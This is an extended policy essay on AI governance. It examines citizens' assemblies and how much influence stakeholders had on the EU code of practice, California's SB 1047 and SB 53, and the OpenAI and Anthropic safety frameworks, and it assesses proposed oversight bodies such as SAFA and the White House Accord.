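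Assemblies are also slow. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate took about nine months, and a developer may release several models in that time. An assembly therefore couldn't be held for each release, but it could set limits in advance and review them every year or two. Those limits wouldn't cover a danger that nobody had foreseen. If one emerged, a standing panel with rotating members could meet at short notice, or the rules could require the company to hold back the model until the next meeting. Companies would dislike the second option, and it would be reasonable only if the next meeting were no more than weeks away.

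The most serious objection to Landemore's proposal is that it would be hard to enforce. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's 149 proposals "without filter", then rejected some of them, and parliament weakened others. France had a president and a parliament that could have carried out the proposals, but there is no global equivalent, and President Trump has rejected global control of AI. Landemore replies that governments in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will cooperate, not coercion, but this works only if they would prefer to slow down together.

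A regional assembly could be more closely tied to a body with enforcement powers. The European Commission already convenes panels of about 150 randomly chosen Europeans on subjects such as food waste, and under the AI Act it can restrict or recall a dangerous model. It could ask a panel what level of risk Europeans would accept, and use the answer when judging whether a developer's criteria are strict enough. The answer would represent only Europeans, but a developer that wanted to sell its model in Europe could not simply ignore it.

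### Consultation without control

A company that held an assembly on catastrophic risk could still accept the recommendations it liked, drop the rest, and tell regulators that it had consulted the public. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of this in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), calling it "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes unpaid clicks that help to train a model. Participation as consultation is usually a short exercise in which designers decide what to do with the advice. Participation as justice involves a lasting relationship in which people share power over the design.

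Abeba Birhane and colleagues also warn, in *Power to the People?* (2022), that companies can co-opt participation and that it shouldn't replace other forms of democratic control. One of their positive examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. Māori speakers recorded hundreds of hours of their language, which Te Hiku used to build speech recognition tools. The broadcaster kept control of the recordings and refused to hand them to technology companies. The speakers' community had power because it owned something the companies wanted, whereas the people who voted on Anthropic's statements had nothing comparable to withhold.

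Some supporters of public participation give critics reason to worry. Rose argues that it would "ease anxiety, and boost adoption" of AI. Both would benefit companies, but they would benefit the public only if the systems also became safer. He also cites Tang's finding that new forms of participation helped raise trust in Taiwan's government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan changed its government in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic unusually well, so participation may explain only part of the rise.

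Companies still learn something from consultation, and some act on it. OpenAI changed its Model Spec, and Anthropic trained and tested a model on the public's principles. But both companies decided what to do with the results only after the consultation. By contrast, when British Columbia set up an assembly on electoral reform in 2004, the provincial government committed beforehand to hold a referendum on any new voting system the assembly recommended. The government therefore could not quietly drop the assembly's proposal, which won 58% of the vote, short of the 60% it needed.

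A developer that wanted to transfer some power to the public would need to commit itself to an assembly's decision before knowing what it was. An independent body would have to choose the assembly's members and write the question, with funding the company couldn't cut off if it disliked the result. Someone other than the company would also have to judge whether a model met the assembly's limit. None of the companies' exercises has met these conditions.

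A developer could do much of this without waiting for a new law. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company wrote into its framework that it would not release a model above an assembly's risk limit, the state's Attorney General could seek a fine if it released one anyway. However, the company could rewrite the framework the following month. To make the promise last, it would also have to give up the right to change that clause without going back to the assembly.

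## Does the choice of stakeholders change which safeguards are adopted?

No developer or legislature has written the same safety policy both with and without campaign groups, so the next best way to see whether their involvement matters is to compare successive drafts. If a risk or safeguard is added after a party gains access to the drafters, or removed after the party loses access, that party's influence may explain the change. The evidence is stronger if the party had asked for that exact change, and stronger still if the drafters give the request as their reason.

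A text can also change between drafts because a competitor releases a model with weaker safeguards, an accident frightens legislators, or a foreign government threatens tariffs. Drafters may also decide for themselves that a clause was a mistake, and a company that had complained about it will then look more influential than it was. Four sets of documents have enough recorded history to test for stakeholder influence: the EU's code of practice, two California bills, OpenAI's two frameworks, and Anthropic's policy as it changed during 2026.

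### Who took part in the European code

According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), nearly 1,000 people attended the online meeting that opened the drafting of the code on 30 September 2024. They came from AI developers, businesses that build on AI models, industry bodies, civil society, copyright holders and universities. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, and participants could comment in working groups and in writing.

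The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers, as the code's "main addressees", also had their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The first was on 23 October 2024, before a draft existed, and the fourth was in late March 2025.

The most detailed criticism of this arrangement is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. It draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. About 15 of the companies reportedly invited to the developers' workshops, nearly half, were American. The other 350 or so organisations couldn't unmute themselves or type comments during meetings. They had to submit questions in advance, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes from other participants. The European Commission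 had promised everyone minutes of the workshops, but insiders said participants never received them. Civil society got one workshop, after the third draft, and one participant recalled officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

Industry had the opposite complaint. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. Two lawyers made a similar argument in IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* (2024), estimating that developers made up about 4% of participants. They pointed out that under the AI Act, the AI Office may invite developers to help draw up the code, while other parties only "support" the process. They also thought the chairs were too academic.

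Both complaints can be accurate, because one is about numbers and the other about access. A company with a small share of the seats but a regular private meeting with the drafters probably has more influence than a charity with one employee following the whole process. Still, the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society, and one think-tank researcher told the investigators that the arrangement was a compromise.

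Neither side trusted the consultants. In 2024, the two lawyers warned against letting outside firms screen participants' comments. In June 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the campaign groups were taking a complaint about the firms' conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman. The lead firm, Wavestone, won a partner award from Microsoft while supporting the AI Office. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Nobody has shown that they left anything out, but few participants could check.

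### Which risks companies had to assess

The table follows two parts of the code through its four versions.

| Version | Risks every company had to assess | Outside assessment before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | "Sufficient independent expert testing", with the circumstances left open |
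| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, except that automated AI research becomes a capability to consider | Required in specified cases; the company can assess the model itself if it finds no qualified assessor |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination becomes optional, leaving four | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four, plus a duty to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights | Required unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or a search finds no qualified evaluator |

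The change that campaigners most often blame on lobbying made it optional for companies to treat discrimination as a systemic risk. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) included discrimination among six risks that every company "will treat" as systemic. Google and Microsoft later sent EU governments papers asking for this to become optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that their requests used identical words. The code's third draft made the change they had asked for.

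When someone requests a specific change and it is then made, that is fairly good evidence that the request had an influence. But developers' access to the chairs hadn't changed. They had met the chairs before the first draft, which still included discrimination, so the workshops alone can't explain why it disappeared in March.

The politics had changed by March. In February, the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation at the Paris summit, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. The Commission had begun to promise lighter rules, and its technology commissioner said the code would not create "any extra burden". Any of these could have made the drafters more cautious, even if Google and Microsoft had never written their papers.

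*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, attributes the change to a narrow reading of the AI Act, in which a risk is systemic only if it results from a model's most advanced capabilities. Drafters who accepted this reading would have had to move discrimination regardless of who asked for it, because less capable models can discriminate just as easily. CDT thought the reading was wrong, because the Act's recitals mention harmful bias and discrimination. The companies also argued that the code went beyond the Act, so the code's text would be the same whether the drafters were conceding to them or had changed their legal opinion.

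Campaigners' accounts of the third draft also need some care. The joint letter in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected to the downgrading of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Of the risks in dispute, only discrimination lost a compulsory place. Privacy had never been on the compulsory list, and in the first draft the chairs had asked how the code should deal with the two kinds of abusive image. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* is more exact. A second, weaker category of risk had existed from the start, and the third draft changed its label from "additional" to "optional".

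The civil society workshop came next, along with the joint letter and a protest from eight current and former members of the European Parliament. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list. However, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final code requires companies to list potential systemic risks from several broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, before deciding which ones matter. Campaigners gained access late and the text then changed slightly in their favour, but the three events were too close together to tell which of them made a difference.

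### When outsiders had to test the model

The evidence on outside assessment is better because the chairs explained their decisions. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) has notes after many of the measures on what participants wanted and what the chairs did in response.

Developers objected that there were too few qualified assessors for compulsory outside assessment, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the requirement could turn into a system of approval before release. Other participants wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft. The chairs kept the requirement but limited it to certain cases, and let companies assess a model themselves if they couldn't find a qualified assessor. They also made clear that a company could reject an assessor's advice as long as it recorded the disagreement.

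The deadline for the report on each model also changed. The first draft required a company to send it to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The second required it only by the day of release and encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The chairs said they made this change because developers feared an earlier deadline might suggest they needed approval, which ties the change to the developers' request. For the model that could help attackers break into hospital networks, the AI Office was no longer guaranteed a chance to read the company's case before attackers could use the model.

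The final code also weakened a less noticeable clause. In the first draft, each company had to state when its decisions would need input or "authorisation" from outside bodies such as the AI Office. In the final code, it only has to describe whether and how outsiders influence those decisions.

Outsiders also won some changes. Participants of all kinds had asked who would count as an adequate assessor, and in response the second draft set out criteria for expertise, security and independence. It also contained a fuller safe harbour for independent researchers, to which few participants had objected. The chairs added detail on whistleblowing at the request of "a variety of stakeholders". These changes burden developers much less than a test that could delay a release.

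When the Commission received the final code in July 2025, industry groups mostly called it too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had given in to technology companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. These complaints show only that both sides wanted more, not that the drafters got the balance about right. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, welcomed parts of the result but objected in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* to closed-door talks with industry during the drafting.

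The companies' strongest advantage may have been their ability to refuse to sign, rather than their meetings. The code is voluntary and would have been nearly worthless without the largest developers. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. By contrast, the drafting continued when Reporters Without Borders walked out.

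### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill than the law now in force. SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

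Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group's final report, in June 2025, favoured public transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside assessment and a system for reporting incidents, but did not endorse a particular bill. Wiener drew on the group's work when he expanded SB 53 that July, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

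| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Who had asked for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | Disappeared | Safety groups wanted it; OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors opposed the bill |
| Ability to shut the model down completely | Yes | Disappeared | Supporters of open models, including Li, objected |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | Disappeared; an earlier version had audits from 2030 | Safety groups wanted audits; the expert group favoured outside assessment in general |
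| Identity checks by operators of large computing clusters | Yes | Disappeared | Anthropic had asked legislators to drop them |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with the full text available to the Attorney General | Survived, without an express right to the full text | The expert group wanted transparency; Anthropic supported public plans |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Survived, usually within 15 days | The expert group recommended reporting |
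| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Survived | Employees of AI companies and the expert group |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Survived | Academics and smaller companies short of computing power |
| Public report on each new model | No | Added | The expert group wanted more transparency |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Added | Safety researchers had warned about models used only inside companies |

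Of the parties in this case, Li comes closest to having gained access. In August 2024, she argued publicly that SB 1047 would harm academic research and open models, partly because of its shutdown requirement. She then helped lead the group whose report shaped the bill's replacement, which had no shutdown requirement. She had also founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against SB 1047.

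But Newsom's position explains more of the change than Li's role does. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and Newsom had just rejected a bill that would have made developers liable for harm their models caused. Wiener therefore had good reason to drop liability, whoever led the expert group. The group's report also supported outside assessment more than the law that followed, so it doesn't explain why the audits were dropped.

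Anthropic influenced the text of SB 1047 but not whether it became law. In July 2024, it asked for several amendments, including the removal of a proposed state agency and limits on penalties before any harm had happened. Legislators made some of these changes in August, and Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they accepted the EU code or made a suitable agreement with the federal government, but it got a narrower clause that allows state officials to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports.

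Another possible explanation is that the surviving safeguards were ones the leading developers had already adopted. By 2025, they were publishing safety frameworks, as they had promised in Seoul, and reports on new models. Legislators could require both with less opposition because the companies would have to change little. Most of the duties that were dropped would have required new practices or made developers accountable to additional people or bodies.

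National politics mattered too. On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Wiener published his expanded version of SB 53 eight days later. If the ban had passed, SB 53 might have stayed a modest bill about whistleblowers and public computing, whatever the experts recommended.

The change affected which dangers the law covers. SB 1047 covered mass casualties from an attack on critical infrastructure if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The hospital model would probably have qualified, but it probably wouldn't under SB 53's narrower definition if a criminal gang directed the attack. Hospitals had no noticeable part in the debate over either bill.

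### One company writing for two audiences

OpenAI's frameworks allow a more direct comparison because the company wrote about the same subject both for itself and for regulators. In December 2023, its first Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. Under that framework, OpenAI would not release a model that still scored above "medium" on any of the four after safeguards. In February 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion.

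That April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would now track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The announcement doesn't state which of these criteria persuasion didn't meet. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

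Persuasion returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", one of four risks in the framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators. The category includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI almost certainly added it because the European code requires companies to address manipulation, since California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it.

OpenAI's practice changed in April 2025, at least on paper, because a high score for persuasion would no longer stop a release. The 2026 document doesn't restore that condition. OpenAI also doesn't yet estimate how severe or probable the harm from manipulation would be, though it does for the other three risks. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with the problem better than testing beforehand, which is roughly what it said in 2025.

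So the regulators restored the name of a risk but, as far as an outsider can tell, not the safeguard that used to go with it. OpenAI may be right about monitoring, since an influence operation depends on how people use a model over weeks, which a laboratory test can't easily capture. But monitoring after release can't help a company decide whether to release the model.

The dates suggest that regulators had little effect before the rule was final. OpenAI dropped persuasion on 15 April 2025, five weeks after the third draft of the EU code listed manipulation as compulsory, so the draft evidently wasn't enough to keep it in. The final rule got it into a document in 2026, shortly before the Commission could begin to impose fines.

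OpenAI thanked its own staff, outside researchers and "industry peers" for their contributions to the 2025 update, but did not say who had proposed removing persuasion. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the announcement does not connect that clause to the removal of persuasion.

### Whose concerns explain Anthropic's revisions?

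Anthropic publishes a record of each change to its policy, which makes it easier to study than most developers. The most important change of 2026 came on 24 February, in version 3.0. Until then, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 lets it continue in that case if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests couldn't clearly establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards needed for future models would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. On the last point, it cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The post explains the restructuring as a whole and doesn't discuss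 the pause by name.

No outside stakeholder seems to have asked Anthropic to remove the promise. The best explanation for its removal is that competitors hadn't made an equivalent promise and governments hadn't forced them to. A rival laboratory can therefore weaken Anthropic's policy without taking part in setting it. This explanation is plausible but far from certain, because Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the change and its own account is the main evidence for its motives.

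The policy rewrite probably coincided only by chance with Anthropic's public dispute that week with the US Department of War over military uses of its models. That dispute was about what customers may do with a model, and a company would need longer than a week to rewrite a policy of this length.

Version 3.1, in April, is the clearest case of outsiders changing the text. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research and, in response to readers, added that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. The addition permits a pause that the company had previously been obliged to make, so it did not restore the promise whose loss some readers regretted.

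Version 3.2 came four weeks later and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside review, along with regular briefings from Anthropic. This time the company gave no reason. The trustees may have asked for these powers, or METR's trial reviews may have shown that somebody other than management should choose the reviewer. Critics of version 3.0 may also have influenced the change. The trust gained from it but wasn't necessarily responsible for it.

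Some earlier revisions can be explained without any outside influence. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that this would prevent rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. In both cases the company had just found out, or was about to find out, what following its own rule would require. Policies often change for this reason, and a timeline of who attended which meeting would not show it.

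### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande studied industry influence more systematically in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

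Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers work on, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, and the capture of academic research, for example through funding, in 10. Information management came up in 9, and the media and the social status of people in the industry came up in 7 each.

These figures count how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was also small and limited to American policy. But the ranking helps in reading the four cases, because comparing drafts almost completely misses the most commonly mentioned channel. If companies persuade everyone before the first draft that frontier safety means weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, no draft will include a clause about welfare systems, and comparing drafts won't reveal the companies' influence. The researchers recommended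 more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, more openness about lobbying, and better access for civil society.

Spending on lobbying has grown since those interviews. In October 2025, the campaign groups behind the investigation of the EU code reported that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions, about a third more than two years earlier. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the number of members of the European Parliament. In the United States, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

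The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that in January 2026 the same groups argued that the Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package to loosen several digital laws, was largely the product of such lobbying. They based this partly on similarities between the companies' messages and the Commission's. The AI part of the package is now law and postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Similar wording is a reasonable clue, but the Commission had its own reasons for wanting simpler rules, including slow growth in Europe, and officials can borrow a company's phrases for a decision they've already made.

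AI companies also disagree about regulation. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Total spending isn't a good measure of pressure for weaker rules, because some of it supports stronger ones. A company that backs stronger rules may still gain if they burden its competitors more.

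### Cause and coincidence

The best-supported finding is a small change to the European code in December 2024. Developers changed when and how outsiders would check their models, and its drafters said so. Readers' effect on Anthropic's version 3.1 is about as well documented, but it concerned wording. Two companies asked for discrimination to be removed from the compulsory list, as it was, but American pressure, the Commission's change of direction and a narrower reading of the law all favoured removal in the same few weeks. The published drafts don't show how much each of these four influences contributed.

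In each case, the parties with the most influence could refuse something. Developers could decline to sign the European code, and Newsom could veto a bill. The Commission's future power to fine companies probably led OpenAI to include manipulation in its document, and competitors affected Anthropic's promise by declining to make a similar one. Groups that could only comment mostly won clearer definitions, better complaint channels and protection for whistleblowers. These are useful, but few of them would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

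This pattern comes from four cases with unusually good records, all from Europe or the United States, and it might not hold elsewhere. The most important comparison is also missing, because no case gave patients or any other affected community a veto or a seat among the drafters. The cases therefore can't show which safeguards such a group would have demanded, or whether its demands would have made anyone safer.

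## Who would sit on the bodies now proposed to oversee frontier AI?

In 2026, AI developers and the US government proposed or set up several bodies to oversee frontier models. Most still had unfilled seats in December, so patients, academics and smaller companies could ask for one. The value of a seat depends on who appoints the members, who funds the body, who can be heard, whether the body can block a release, and who can appeal.

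### What the companies ask for

In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compare recent policy statements from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and a 2023 statement from Microsoft. They think the most consequential disagreement is about whether to slow or stop frontier development.

Anthropic asks for a new agency that could test frontier models and block releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It also proposes ways to keep outside assessors independent, such as assigning them to companies at random. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a system that included random assignment, which is some evidence for this part of the proposal. Microsoft's older plan goes further in one respect, because a regulator would license the data centres used for training as well as the models.

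A federal agency would probably hear from more people than any developer now promises to consult. US agencies generally have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before adopting it, so a patients' association could object to the agency's definition of a significant risk.

Developers could appeal more easily than the public. If the agency blocked a model that could help attackers break into hospital networks, the developer could challenge the decision in court. If the agency allowed the release, a patient who challenged it would have to show a concrete and imminent injury. The Supreme Court also held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should usually not review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Congress could correct this imbalance by giving affected groups a right of appeal in the law that created the agency.

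OpenAI wants the government to expand CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and make it the main federal testing body. CAISI can't currently halt a model's release, and the proposal doesn't address whether it should be able to. More staff and money would therefore improve the tests without changing who decides whether a model is released. OpenAI also wants every state to require independent audits, public safety frameworks and incident reports. It hopes these state laws will lead to a national standard, with the federal government handling national security and highly technical reviews.

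Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Developers would certify themselves to FARO before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, and officials would have no discretionary power to block the release. Established audit firms would check each company once a year, at first mainly on whether it had followed its own stated process. Such an audit can detect that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but not that it had promised too little. Google's plan includes three procedural protections for the audited companies, but the comparison mentions none for anyone else.

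Meta rejects review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. He would have developers give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. Officials would then learn about a model earlier than under the other proposals. But a model can gain abilities late in training, and developers usually add many of the safeguards towards the end, so officials wouldn't know whether the finished model was safe. Officials who depended on the developers' staff might also find it hard to disagree with the developers, which can lead to regulatory capture.

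### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) traces the idea to July, when Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body with US government backing. OpenAI said on 15 September that the largest companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

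Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December.

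Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted the government involved. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, the White House had drafted an executive order on a public-private regulator. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, who are both outside the group, publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

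SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should keep promises they have already made, and certify auditors. The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complicated tests, so a private body could do some of the work OpenAI would give to a public one.

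The group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 names six people:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, the founder of METR
- Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI.

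The group had not approached all of them, and some may no longer be candidates. Between them, they have worked for administrations of both parties and know a lot about testing models, but none is known mainly for representing consumers, workers or patients.

The last two names also show how few people the field has to choose from. If Barnes advised SAFA, she might help write the standards for certifying organisations like her own. Christiano could be advising both a public tester and a private one while sitting on a board connected to a company that both would test. SAFA could address much of this conflict of interest by requiring advisers to disclose their interests and step aside from some decisions, but it would need those rules before it certified anyone.

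SAFA's most important power may be deciding which models need assessment. The first round will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download. SAFA's standards could still cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the standards will keep out competitors who had no part in writing them.

This has happened with other products. In 1980, manufacturers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic pipes in its electrical code, which many American cities and states adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, which rejected the plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the largest of these manufacturers had no immunity from an antitrust claim.

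No developer of open models could follow a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a model after release, because other people keep copies. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but three companies whose best models are all closed should not be the only ones to decide on it.

### What the SEC adds to FINRA

The companies modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms and lives mostly on their fees. Austin argues that this works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. The SEC is involved at nearly every stage of a FINRA rule:

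1. FINRA sends the draft to the SEC, which publishes it so that anyone can comment.
2. The SEC approves or rejects it, normally within 45 days of publication and at most within 240. Some rules can take effect immediately, and the SEC can suspend them afterwards.
3. Nearly every firm that trades securities with the public has to obey the rule, because federal law requires these firms to belong to FINRA.
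4. If a firm breaks the rule, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.
5. If FINRA fails to enforce its own rules, the SEC can restrict its activities, remove its directors or revoke its registration.

SAFA would have none of these safeguards. If it adopted a test of whether a model can break into a hospital network, hospitals would have no right to see the draft beforehand, and a developer whose model failed could leave SAFA. A small testing firm that SAFA refused to certify could not appeal to a public body.

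The law also requires at least one director on FINRA's board to represent investors and the companies that issue securities, and FINRA's own rules require more public members than industry ones. But the board appoints the public members, so investors don't choose them. If SAFA copied this arrangement, patients could get a representative on its board, but the other directors would probably choose that person.

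A body with real power may legally need a public supervisor. In 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought that letting a private body expel a firm on its own was probably unconstitutional. So if Congress wanted SAFA to be able to keep companies out of the market, it would probably have to put a public agency above SAFA.

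Evidence from other industries also suggests that private bodies work poorly unless their members face penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They found that members improved their environmental performance no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly.

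The nuclear industry has a better record. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that the institute raised standards partly because a federal regulator backed it. Managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania disregarded the institute's criticisms for years. They didn't make changes until the regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

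Supervision can fail too. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's firm and missed his fraud, even though the SEC had received six substantial complaints about him over 16 years.

California could enforce SAFA's standards against a developer that wrote them into its published framework, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives customers about meeting a standard. But these powers cover only companies that have already promised to comply, and a company could withdraw its promise.

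### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of its board would oversee all of this. In the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors report to that committee. The reproduced passages do not mention reports to the government or the public.

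The Accord has no legal force, although it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It also doesn't provide for a common auditor chosen by the government or a single way of testing models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, saying they "will aim" to have it meet by the January date. Under the Accord, that committee and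 the internal team share the duty to make sure problems get fixed.

Meta would probably have to change the most under the Accord. Anthropic and OpenAI already use outside reviewers or testers, and their boards oversee safety to some degree. Zuckerberg's policy statement doesn't mention outside audits, and he had rejected industry-wide coordination, but the Accord he signed provides for both.

Several important companies are missing from the accord. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both build models and publish their own safety frameworks. All six companies that signed are American.

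The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could raise antitrust problems because they are competitors. Austin describes the Accord as something like an informal waiver of antitrust law, which the administration could withdraw if the companies agreed to slow down. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing while his agency was investigating several of the companies. An informal waiver would not stop state attorneys general or private companies from bringing antitrust cases, so a small developer that lost business because of an unfair standard could still sue.

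### The Super Intelligence Force

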